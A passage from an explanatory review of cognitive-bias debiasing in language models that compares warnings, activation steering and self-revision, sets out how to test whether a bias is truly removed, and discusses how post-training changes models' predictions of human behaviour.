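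Warnings worked better in *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, a study by Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues. They tested five models from 2024 on yes-or-no questions with an added remark, such as a claim that everyone else had given a certain answer or that a recent news article supported it. A reasoning model, QwQ, identified the type of bias and wrote a warning, which the researchers placed after the remark. The warnings raised average accuracy in all five models, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did better with both the remark and the warning than with neither.

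That last result calls for caution because the remark always named the wrong answer and there were only two answers, so a model could get every question right by choosing the other one. A warning that makes a model distrust the remark then raises accuracy even on questions the model couldn't otherwise answer. A fair test would also include correct remarks, as Chua and colleagues did in their training data.

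The automatic warnings helped least when the user gently suggested an answer, which is probably the cue chatbots encounter most often. QwQ was also poor at recognising this cue, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.91 for the news article and 1.00 for the appeal to what everyone else thought.

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the model's internal state instead of its instructions. A researcher finds a direction in the activations that seems to correspond to the bias and subtracts it while the model runs:

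h′ = h − αv

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the direction and α is the strength. The weights stay the same, so the developer can switch the correction off at any time.

Huang and colleagues obtained v by placing two opposing pieces of guidance before the same question. For judgement questions, one version stated that heuristics "typically provide efficient and reasonable answers" and the other that they "can sometimes lead to systematic errors". The direction v is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of prompts. It therefore reflects a difference between instructions, which may not match the difference between a biased answer and a sound one.

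*CogBias* reports that steering lowered the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, with little loss of ability in Llama-3.3-70B and losses of up to 19 percentage points in Qwen2.5-72B. However, the researchers used strong steering to get these reductions and weaker steering when they tested general abilities on 25 benchmarks, as the table shows.

| Model and family | Strength for the 26–32% reduction | Strength in the ability tests | Bias reduction at that strength | Change in ability (points) |
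|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgement | 2.6 | 0.1 | 6% | +0.1 |
| Llama, information processing | 3.0 | 0.1 | 5% | +0.3 |
| Llama, social | 1.7 | 0.1 | 9% | −0.9 |
| Llama, response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7% | 0.0 |
| Qwen, judgement | 3.0 | 2.2 | 14% | −19.0 |
| Qwen, information processing | 3.0 | 1.8 | 13% | −10.8 |
| Qwen, social | 0.4 | 0.1 | 14% | −0.3 |
| Qwen, response | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15% | −1.1 |

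Llama kept its abilities at steering strengths that removed 5% to 9% of the bias, but the benchmark results don't show that it would keep them at 16 to 30 times those strengths. A preliminary test suggests that it wouldn't. On ten very easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1 and above. The test covered a partly different set of layers, so the comparison is rough. A model this badly damaged may also give fewer answers that count as biased, so damage could account for some of the 26–32% reduction in bias.

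A second control, which subtracted random directions, supports the same conclusion. At a strength of 1.5, subtracting the judgement direction lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121, and subtracting a random direction lowered it by 0.111. Across both models and all four families, none of the eight differences between learned and random directions was statistically significant, and in three cases the random direction did slightly better. Directions learned for one family also worked about as well on the others. Huang and colleagues still think their directions capture something about bias, because those directions were 1.6% more effective overall. But the data fit at least as well with the idea that any large enough disturbance lowers the score.

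### How many right answers steering costs

Gupta and colleagues' July 2026 study gives better evidence that steering can target a bias. They derived their steering directions from the models' behaviour rather than from instructions. These directions corrected 7–20% of the flips, while random directions of the same strength corrected under 5%.

Stronger steering corrects more flips but spoils more right answers. For each model, the researchers tried seven strengths and chose the one that corrected the most flips while preserving at least 90% of the right answers. For Llama, steering at the chosen strength corrected 7.4% of flips. Steering at five times that strength corrected about 29%, but it spoiled more than 10% of the right answers.

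Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model flips. Llama flipped in 47% of cases, so among 100 questions with a misleading cue, steering corrects about 3.5 of the 47 flips and spoils about 1.9 of the 53 right answers. The same calculation for all five models gives:

| Model | Flips corrected | Right answers kept | Net gain per 100 questions with a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
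| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.4% | 96.4% | 1.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6% | 97.7% | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.2% | 90.4% | 1.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.7% | 92.8% | 7.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.1% | 94.8% | 0.9 |

The net gains are approximate because the published percentages are averages over several cues and data sets. Qwen has the highest correction rate but the smallest gain because it flips least often, which leaves it with the most correct answers that the correction can make wrong.

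Steering also lowers accuracy on prompts that contain no misleading cue. The models had correctly answered clean versions of all the same questions without steering, but their accuracy fell to 94–98% with it. Even for OLMo, leaving steering on all the time would produce more right answers overall only if more than a fifth of all prompts contained a misleading cue. For Qwen, the figure is about 70%. Gupta and colleagues suggest switching steering on only when a detector finds signs of the bias, which would avoid most of these errors if the detector were accurate.

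### Exercises borrowed from psychology

Another way to correct a model without retraining is to have it revise its own answer. Raj and colleagues based their method, Debias It Yourself, on five exercises that psychologists teach people to help them break habits of prejudice. Each has three steps. In one, the model recognises the stereotype in a statement such as "Women are too emotional to be good leaders", reflects on why it is inaccurate, and replaces it with a judgement based on skills and experience. The other four are imagining a counterexample, looking for details about the individual, taking that person's perspective and recalling a positive encounter.

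The researchers used the exercises in three ways. They put a worked example in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples, or had the model answer freely and then apply an exercise to its own answer. They tested these methods, and some combinations of them, on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B, alongside eleven earlier debiasing methods.

Most of the reduction in bias came from revision. Revision alone and revision combined with fine-tuning had the top two average ranks on every model, while fine-tuning alone reduced bias only modestly. Fine-tuning on gender stereotypes also reduced bias on other dimensions, such as age and religion, by up to 14.8%. Reasoning scores mostly held steady, whereas some rival methods with similarly low bias lost a lot of reasoning accuracy.

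All the bias benchmarks concern stereotypes, so they can't show whether the method would reduce anchoring, framing or the conjunction fallacy. The exercises wouldn't transfer directly either, since perspective-taking doesn't apply to an irrelevant number. Psychologists have other exercises for errors of judgement, such as asking people to consider the opposite of their first conclusion. A developer could use this exercise as the revision step and test it on the Malberg benchmark.

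It is also unclear how much the psychology contributes. The five exercises gave very similar results, although they involve quite different tasks. Perhaps all five are equally good, or perhaps any prompt to reconsider an answer for bias would work as well. Comparing them with a plain request to check the answer, using the same number of passes, would help settle this. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have become better at producing the kind of answer that scores well on the benchmarks.

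### Choosing between the methods

A chatbot user who can't change the model should start with the prompt. Deleting an irrelevant number is better than warning the model about it, because a deleted number can't affect the answer. To compare two job applicants, the user can ask twice with the order reversed and call it a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of queries, but it works even for a bias that consistency training can't remove. If a biasing cue is hard to delete, a debiasing instruction is worth trying, provided the user first checks how it affects similar questions without a cue.

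For a developer who can retrain the model, consistency training is the better choice when the cue is easy to remove in training but will keep appearing in real conversations. For example, users will keep offering their opinions, and no filter could reliably remove those opinions. The method suits models that already answer well without the cue. If those answers are biased too, the developer needs calculated answers or corrected ratings instead.

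Revision makes sense for a few important decisions, where avoiding a mistake justifies the extra computation of a second pass. Steering is harder to recommend at present because it requires access to the model's activations, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have, and the gains measured so far are small. It may be most useful in research, where researchers can subtract a direction to test whether it influences the answer.

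## Testing whether the bias is gone or only the score has changed

Researchers have judged most of these methods by whether a model's score on a bias test improved. Suppose a developer trains a model on anchoring questions and its bias score falls from 0.40 to 0.05. The developer hopes that random numbers no longer affect the model's estimates, but the score could have fallen for other reasons. The model may have memorised the test questions. It may have learned a habit that works only in the test's format, such as ignoring the number in any question laid out that way. Or it may have learned to ignore every number a user mentions, including the useful ones.

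These explanations predict different results on further tests:

| Why the score improved | New scenarios, same format | A different format | A relevant cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error is gone | Low bias | Low bias | The model uses it |
| The model memorised the questions | Bias returns | Bias returns | The model uses it |
| The model learned the format | Low bias | Bias returns | The model may ignore it in the old format |
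| The model distrusts this type of cue | Low bias | Low bias | The model ignores it |

More than one explanation can be true. A model might have stopped anchoring in most settings and also have memorised some of the questions.

### Memorised questions

Models may have memorised popular psychological questionnaires, which appear all over the internet. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four of them, which cover personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits. They gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item's number, and asked for the item's text. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the answers averaged 0.31, no better than the 0.32 that a generic description of the trait would get. GPT-5 scored 0.56. When the researchers blanked out the key word of an item, GPT-5 restored it 79% of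 the time, while the average model did so 39% of the time.

The models did much better on scoring, matching items to traits with an average of 0.94 out of 1. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because anyone can guess that an item about being "reserved" has to do with extraversion. Han and colleagues also told the models to aim for a particular score on a five-point scale. The models missed the target by 0.45 points on average, and GPT-5 by only 0.10, while random answers would miss by about 1.7.

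Models are familiar with some of the questions and can aim for a particular score when asked. The study didn't test whether they do this without being asked.

For bias tests, the result matters most when the problem is famous. Unlike a personality item, the Linda problem has a correct answer, which many textbooks explain, so a model can pass by recognising the problem and repeating the explanation. Pairs of control and treatment prompts are harder to pass from memory, because the score depends on the difference between two separate conversations and nobody has published the "right" budget for an invented marketing campaign. Recognising the type of test may not be enough to pass, since telling gpt-oss-120b that it was taking an anchoring test did not reduce its anchoring.

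### Famous puzzles with a different answer

A model that is reciting the answer to a famous puzzle should fail when an edit to the puzzle makes that answer wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. In one classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In an altered version, all three ants go clockwise and can't collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4.

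The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the altered versions, o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. A longer prompt that included an instruction not to use memorised solutions raised the accuracy of five open models by 5 to 10 percentage points, but most of the failures remained.

Some of these failures are partly due to the wording of the question. The altered ant puzzle states that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and one model explained that it was reading this as "randomly pick a direction". That is a sensible reading, since the phrase looks like a mistake. The drop in scores therefore overstates how often the models were reciting memorized answers.

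In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) included the Linda problem in a similar experiment. They changed 97 puzzles as little as they could to make the answers obvious. Their Linda description adds that she is active in the feminist movement, and the question asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. OpenAI's o1 chose "bank teller" and explained the conjunction rule at length, although neither option was a conjunction.

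On the standard Linda test, o1 would have looked free of the conjunction fallacy. Its answer to the edited version suggests that it had learned what to say about Linda. This is only one answer from one model, but the wider results suggest the same. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the original puzzles and 19.6% of the easy ones. o1's score fell from 86.7% to 59.8%, and the newer o3's fell much less, from 87.6% to 74.2%.

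A model might also fail the easy puzzles because it can't do the reasoning. To check, the researchers rewrote 64 of the puzzles with new settings but the same logic. In one, colour-changing chameleons became football fans changing teams. All nine models tested did better in the new settings. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. Resemblance to the famous puzzles therefore caused some of the failures.

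The size of that gap is less reliable because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. They told the puzzle writers to keep revising an easy version until large models got it wrong. For the new settings, they kept a version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Both rules widen the gap, so ordinary users would probably see a smaller one.

### Newer models and riddles without a trick

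Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of their 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no riddle to solve. Nine models answered every question ten times and got 84.9% of the real riddles right, but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right.

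In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. The obvious reading is wrong in most riddles on the internet, so the models had learned to avoid it even where it was right. Debiasing data made up entirely of trap questions could teach the same overcorrection.

The researchers also measured memorisation directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest, word for word. For each standard deviation of extra recall, the odds of a correct answer rose by 43% on the original riddle and fell by 24% on the altered one. But memorising a riddle doesn't have to cause this error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Claude's accuracy fell from 97.7% on the originals to 34.6% on the altered versions, while Gemini's fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%.

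All nine models answered without extended reasoning. They might do better with it switched on, since reasoning models generally did better on altered puzzles in Malek and colleagues' study.

### Rewording the Linda and bat-and-ball problems

Another approach is to change the story but keep the answer. *Meaningless is better* (2024) describes a version of the Linda problem by Suri and colleagues, about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat reading in a café. ChatGPT 3.5 failed it. *Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (2024) replaced Linda with Mary, also to keep chatbots from retrieving the published answer. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) uses Bob, a keen environmentalist, and the model has to choose whether he is more likely to work for a renewable energy company or to work for one and also belong to a local environmental group.

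These experiments are old, but rewording a problem can still make a recent model fail. Jev scored perfectly on the classic problem and failed completely on a reworded one.

Rewording a problem can change the order of its options as well as its story. The Bob problem lists the conjunction first, while the Linda problem lists it last, so a model that favours the first option would do worse on Bob even if it reasoned about both in the same way. Each version should appear with its options in both orders.

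If a retest keeps the answer the same, a model can also pass it without being able to judge probabilities. A model that always picks the option with fewer conditions will pass the Linda, Mary and Bob problems, but it will fail Malek and colleagues' version, in which that option is wrong. A retest therefore needs some problems with a new story and the old answer, and others with a familiar story and a new answer.

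*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on 200 variants of the bat-and-ball problem throughout pretraining. OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, switched repeatedly between the intuitive answer and the correct one. The smaller OLMo3-7B mostly stayed with the intuitive answer. If fine-tuning causes similar swings, a developer who compares one saved copy from before debiasing with one from afterwards could mistake a swing for the effect of the method. Testing several saved copies from late in training would reveal such swings.

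### What a held-out split can show

Horter and colleagues trained a model on part of the Malberg benchmark, which its makers had built only for testing. They reported a 25-point gain in accuracy, measured on questions from the same benchmark that they had held out of training.

The model can't have memorised the answers to the test questions, because it never trained on them, but they closely resemble the training questions. Both sets use the same templates and the same A-or-B format, with five variations for each combination of bias and scenario. Horter and colleagues report balancing the data by type of bias, but they don't mention keeping the variations of a scenario together. If they assigned questions at random, with about 80% going to training, the chance that a test question had at least one of its other four variations in the training set was 1 − 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or about 99.8%.

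A stricter split would keep whole scenarios out of training, for instance every question about hospitals. An even stricter one would leave out whole types of bias. If training on 20 biases also reduced the other nine, the model would have learned something more general than 20 templates. With either split, the model might still have learned the benchmark's format, which every question would share.

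Training a model on a benchmark also means that its score is no longer comparable with the scores of models that were not trained on such questions, even if the training and test questions are properly separated. A developer who later builds on the model needs to know about this training, or the low bias score will look like independent evidence that the model is less biased.

### The transfer test

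Testing on a second benchmark is a better check of whether the bias is gone. In Horter and colleagues' transfer test, training on Zhong and colleagues' questions raised accuracy on the Malberg benchmark's anchoring questions from 37.7% to 44.3%. The increase is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing.

The tuned model may still have chosen the biased option more often than not, with a real but small improvement. Or training may have mainly taught the model to answer in the right format. Training gave a bonus for a readable A or B and a penalty for anything else, and the untuned model was a base model, which doesn't reliably follow instructions.

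In an invented example, the untuned model picks at random but fails to give a readable letter a quarter of the time, so it scores 0.75 × 50%, or 37.5%. If training cuts unreadable answers to 11%, the score rises to 0.89 × 50%, or 44.5%. That is almost exactly the reported improvement, though anchoring has not changed.

The published result doesn't separate wrong answers from missing ones, so it can't rule this out. It would help to count only readable answers, and to run the same transfer test on the model that Horter and colleagues trained on the same questions with a fixed β. That model had the same practice in answering A or B but not the correction for bias, so any advantage the debiased model had over it would have to come from the correction. For now, the test is weak evidence that debiasing carries over to other questions.

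### Changing the format

Small changes in format can have large effects on a model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes work by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" in moral dilemmas as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences GPT models had seemed to hold. In other studies Lin reviews, changes such as extra spaces or different punctuation moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

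Researchers should test a debiased model with the same cue in several forms. An anchoring question can ask for a multiple-choice answer, a number or a written recommendation. The anchor can appear in the question itself, in an attached document or in an earlier message about something else. The request can also be disguised as an ordinary task. For example, the model might draft an email proposing a budget instead of choosing an allocation from a list, and a researcher would then record the proposed figure.

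If the model shows little bias when it picks a lettered answer but the bias returns when it writes emails, the training has taught it to pass multiple-choice tests. That is a poor result for a chatbot, because its users mostly ask for written text.

### Overcorrection: a worked example

A model can also pass the bias test in every format and still be worse than before. Suppose a museum had 100,000 visitors last year, and a model estimates 80,000 when the prompt contains no other number. Four more prompts each add one number. Two of these numbers come from a random number generator, one is a ticket count that misses some free entries, and one is the director's estimate.

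The table compares three models. The untrained model moves halfway from its own estimate to any number it is given. The second model ignores every number. The third ignores random numbers and moves three-quarters of the way towards informed ones. The figures are invented and are given in thousands of visitors, with the error in brackets.

| Number in the prompt | Untrained model | Ignores every number | Ignores only random numbers |
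|---|---|---|---|
| Random: 20 | 50 (50) | 80 (20) | 80 (20) |
| Random: 140 | 110 (10) | 80 (20) | 80 (20) |
| Ticket count: 96 | 88 (12) | 80 (20) | 92 (8) |
| Director's estimate: 112 | 96 (4) | 80 (20) | 104 (4) |
| Average error | 19 | 20 | 13 |

An ordinary anchoring test uses only the two random numbers. The untrained model's answers differ by 60 when the anchors differ by 120, so its anchoring index is 0.5. Both of the other models have a perfect index of 0, but the one that ignores every number is slightly less accurate overall than the untrained model. Its average error is 20 on both random and informed numbers, while the untrained model's is 30 on random numbers and 8 on informed ones.

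If a share p of the numbers in real prompts are random and so irrelevant, the untrained model's average error is 30p + 8(1 − p), while the model that ignores every number has an average error of 20 whatever p is. Ignoring every number therefore improves accuracy only if more than about 55% of the numbers users mention are irrelevant, and users rarely mention random numbers.

Jhang's comparison between random and reliable numbers reveals this problem, provided the researcher reports both indices. The untrained model scores 0.5 on both, the model that ignores everything scores 0 on both, and the model that ignores only random numbers scores 0 for those and 0.75 for reliable ones. Reporting only the difference between the indices would hide the contrast between the first two models, because it is 0 for each.

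Training can also overcorrect a bias, as it may have done with the forecasts of share returns. In an anchoring test, an overcorrected model would lower its estimate after seeing a high random number. A researcher who records only whether the answer moved towards the anchor would count this as success, so the results need to include both the direction and the size of the shift.

### A test protocol

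Many of these weaknesses are common across language model benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks and asked whether each one measured what it was supposed to, a property known as construct validity. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and about half gave evidence that their scores were valid. The review ends with an eight-part checklist for people who build benchmarks, most of which also applies to testing whether debiasing worked.

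The checklist starts with a definition. Before training, the developer should write down which cue shouldn't affect the answer, which cues should, and how large a change would count as success. It also helps to train a control model on prompts without the misleading cue, as Chua and colleagues did, to measure the effect of extra practice. The tests themselves can then follow this order:

1. **New scenarios.** Write questions about subjects that don't appear in the training data. For well-known problems, include versions with a new story and versions with a new answer. Bean and colleagues recommend choosing questions so that they represent the whole range of the task, which here means the situations in which people will use the model.

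2. **Other formats.** Ask for letters, numbers and free text, and change the order of the options. Count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Bean and colleagues suggest letting a model retry when it gets the format wrong, so that clumsiness with the format doesn't count as bias.

3. **Relevant cues.** Pair each irrelevant cue with an informative one that looks similar, such as a random number and a measurement. The first should have no effect, and the second should improve the answer.

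4. **Untrained biases.** Test biases that the training data did not cover. A fall in these suggests that the model learned something general. A rise is a side effect, like the one Knipper and colleagues saw with more detailed prompts.

5. **General ability.** Give both models a broad exam and a set of ordinary requests. A model can answer familiar exam questions from memory even after its reasoning has got worse, so some should be in new words. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) sets out two ways to rewrite them. One replaces the wording completely, and the other describes the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them.

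6. **Several seeds.** Repeat the whole training, and ask each question more than once. Report the spread of the results as well as the average.

7. **Private questions.** Keep some questions unpublished and use them only for the final test.

Training with more seeds lets the developer detect smaller effects. With three trained models and three controls, as calculated earlier, a typical bias score has to change by roughly 0.2 before chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten of each, the standard error falls from about 0.08 to 0.045, and a change of 0.09 is enough. Repeating a leading chatbot's full post-training ten times is too expensive, so developers of the largest models may have to test the method on smaller models, where ten LoRA runs may be affordable, and accept some uncertainty about whether the result applies to the larger ones.

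Repeating the same questions takes less work and shows whether a model answers consistently. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 short questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning gave the right answer 80.3% of the time but was right in every run on only 74.0% of the questions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 74.3% and 58.0%. Tang describes ten runs per question but also gives a total of 300 answers per model, which would mean three. If there were only three, more runs would probably expose more errors, so the share of questions that a model always gets right is probably even lower than these figures suggest. A debiased model that gets a question right in most runs will still mislead some of the people who ask it.

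Averages also don't show why an answer was wrong, and Bean and colleagues recommend studying the errors themselves. Correct answers are worth studying too, because the score doesn't show how the model reached them. On one of Malek and colleagues' easy puzzles, o1 correctly answered that all the chameleons could end up the same colour, but it adapted the proof for the original puzzle and missed the obvious solution of pairing off the two equal groups.

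Private questions are the hardest part to maintain. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did noticeably worse on a newer set of similar problems, probably because the original problems were in their training data. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find a test in their training data and remove it. A canary string works only if developers look for it. Testing another company's model also means sending that company the questions, so a set may need replacing after a few uses. Where a program can generate the questions, as with forecasting, the developer can make a new set for each test.

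Few teams will do all of this for every change to a model, and Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item. They suggest publishing the checklist with an explanation for anything left out. A team with little time should probably start with relevant cues and a second format. Both need only a few hundred new questions and no further training, and together they can reveal whether a model has learned only the test format or stopped using what its users tell it.

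## Predicting people after human-like errors are trained out

A debiased model can pass every test in that protocol and still predict people's behaviour less accurately than before. This matters to anyone who uses a model to anticipate mistakes, such as a teacher planning a lesson or a health service checking how patients will misread a leaflet. Researchers also increasingly use language models in place of human participants in surveys and experiments. All these users need a model that predicts the answers people actually give, right or wrong.

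### The cost on a single question

Suppose 70% of people say that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, and the other 30% correctly say 5 cents. Researchers often score a prediction by its negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a person's actual answer. Lower scores are better. Averaged over many people, the score on this question is:

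score = −(0.7 × ln p(10 cents) + 0.3 × ln p(5 cents))

The table gives the score for four invented models, along with how often each model's most likely answer matches a person's.

| Model | p(10 cents) | p(5 cents) | Score | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the same spread of answers as people | 70% | 30% | 0.61 | 70% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Makes the common error almost every time | 95% | 5% | 0.93 | 70% |
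| Debiased | 5% | 95% | 2.11 | 30% |

The debiased model does much worse than a coin toss, because it gives a probability of only 5% to the answer most people choose. The third model makes the same mistake as most people, but it also does worse than a coin toss, because it gives too low a probability to the correct answer, which some people choose.

Debiasing can also improve predictions of people's answers. If 90% of people answer a question correctly, raising the model's probability for the correct answer from 60% to 95% lowers its expected log loss from 0.55 to 0.35. Removing errors should therefore make predictions worse mainly on questions that many people get wrong.

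### Base models and chatbots on Psych-201

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They built Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript contains one person's whole session, including the instructions. In one experiment, participants press one key for real English compounds, such as "seaplane", and another for invented ones, such as "bunkpunk". A model reads the transcript up to each response, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the key the person pressed.

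The researchers compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with post-trained versions of the same models, using participants they had set aside for testing. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average difference in Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training that adds vision.

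These effects are small, since psychologists conventionally call even a d of 0.2 small. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a d of 0.20 corresponded to a change of 0.14 in the log-likelihood score. If the spread of scores is similar in Psych-201, reasoning training adds roughly 0.10 to the score, so a model that gave a typical human response a probability of 50% before the training would give it about 45% afterwards. That difference hardly matters for a single prediction, but a consistent shift of this size could distort a simulated survey.

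The gap has grown across generations of instruction-tuned Qwen models, with an average d of 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so the growing gap means that post-training cancels more of the improvement, not that newer chatbots necessarily predict people worse than older ones. This trend comes from only one model family, and the mix of sizes differs between generations because Qwen's developers have not released large base models for the latest ones.

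### How much of the loss comes from removing errors

The loss appeared in every type of experiment but was largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest a different cause for each. People rely on heuristics when they reason, which a base model may pick up from text and which reasoning training then replaces with correct answers. Psycholinguistic tasks are close to what a base model first learns, which is how people use words, and post-training moves the model away from that.

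If this is right, part of the loss has little to do with cognitive biases, since hesitating over "bunkpunk" isn't a fallacy. The models had also received only general post-training, which can add or remove biases, and none aimed at a particular bias. The averages therefore can't show how large the loss would be if a developer trained a model only to ignore anchors, for example. The developer could measure how well the model predicts human responses before and after that training, separately for anchoring questions and for everything else.

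Overconfidence is another possible explanation, but it could account for only some of the loss. People answer inconsistently, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one response will score badly even if it picks the most common one, like the third model in the table. Overconfidence alone, however, wouldn't change how often a model's most likely response matches people's. Binz and colleagues found that, in experiments with a fixed set of options, post-trained models matched people less often than the base models did. Post-training must therefore have changed which response the models gave the highest probability, as in the fourth row.

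The format of the prompts doesn't explain the gap either. Chatbots normally receive text with markers that separate the user's words from their own. The instruction-tuned models predicted people even less accurately with these markers, so the researchers ran the main comparison without the markers.

### Where post-training improves predictions

Post-training doesn't always make predictions worse. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each round. The model read the rules and the conversation so far, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "accept" and "reject" with what the person did.

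| Task | Comparisons won by the base model | Comparisons won by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with a single round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal occurred within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model won 61 comparisons and the base model 32. From the second round on, the base model won 82 and the post-trained model 4. The researchers attribute this to a difference in how people play: in a single round they stay fairly close to the game-theoretic solution, but once they have a shared history they retaliate, bluff and return favours. Human raters reward fair, cooperative answers, so preference training teaches a model to predict behaviour that people approve of. On this account, the post-trained models predict that people will be more logical and better behaved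 than they are.

Some of the differences between base and post-trained models were large. In bargaining, the correlation between predictions and people's decisions was typically 0.22 higher for base models with under 3 billion parameters than for their post-trained versions, and 0.36 higher for those with at least 14 billion. One weakness is that the people in these games were playing against language models, usually without knowing it, and might have behaved differently with human opponents.

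The results for single rounds and lotteries seem to contradict Binz and colleagues, who found a loss in every type of experiment, including economic games and risky choices. Differences in scoring may explain this. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart used correlations, which don't penalise overconfidence. A model that predicts 99% whenever 70% of people choose an option, and 1% whenever 30% do, has a perfect correlation but a log-likelihood score of 1.39, twice as bad as always predicting 50%. The models also had different information. In Psych-201, a model is usually given the person's earlier responses before it predicts the next one, which is more like the later rounds of a game than the first.

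Not every kind of answer becomes less human as models improve. Bini and colleagues found that larger models had more human-like preferences but more rational beliefs.

### Better judgement and a worse fit to novices

If people and models both make errors, training a model to reason better should at first make its answers more like people's, then less like them as it begins to make fewer errors than people do. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*. They used 121 board games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses, such as one with a larger board or one where only diagonal lines count. More than 450 people judged how the games would turn out or how much fun they would be, without playing them first. Each model answered the same questions 20 times.

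For 78 of the games, the researchers could also estimate the result under perfect play. They used R² to measure agreement, meaning the share of the variation in one set of judgements that the other set accounts for. People's judgements had an R² of 0.62 with perfect play. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.38 when it reasoned step by step, o1 0.50, o3 0.71 and GPT-5 0.82.

Agreement with people rose from GPT-4 through o1 to o3, then fell with GPT-5. The judgements of o3 were close to those of a simple program that imitates a novice player. GPT-5's judgements were closer to those of a program that searches many possible continuations, which few novices could do in their heads. So GPT-5 agreed with people less than o3 did because it made fewer of their mistakes.

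The evidence for the decline comes from one pair of models from one company, and the judgements of fun showed no clear pattern. Both models are also old. But the result fits the earlier finding that human-like errors appeared in the larger GPT-3 models and then nearly vanished in ChatGPT. It also suggests that a model's good fit to people can be temporary. A researcher who validated o3 as a stand-in for novices could not assume that its successor would match them as well.

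### Acting like a person and knowing how people act

None of this proves that the better models are less able to predict people. A psychology lecturer who always solves the bat-and-ball problem can still tell you that most students will say 10 cents. Similarly, the debiased model in the table might put 95% on the correct answer when solving the problem but 70% on "10 cents" when asked what people say. Its score as a predictor would then be 0.61, the best possible. Collins and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the human participants, so they mainly measured the models' own judgments of the games.

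They could also instruct o3 to come closer to perfect play, but found it harder to get GPT-5 to imitate a novice. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart tried a prompt that explicitly asked what a human would do, and base models won 105 of the 108 comparisons. However, the models had to give a probability immediately, and a post-trained model might do better if it could first reason about how people behave.

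The evidence on how well language models predict people's choices is discouraging, though most of it is old. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 test in which five models were asked to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The test used 9,831 problems from a large collection of human choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule.

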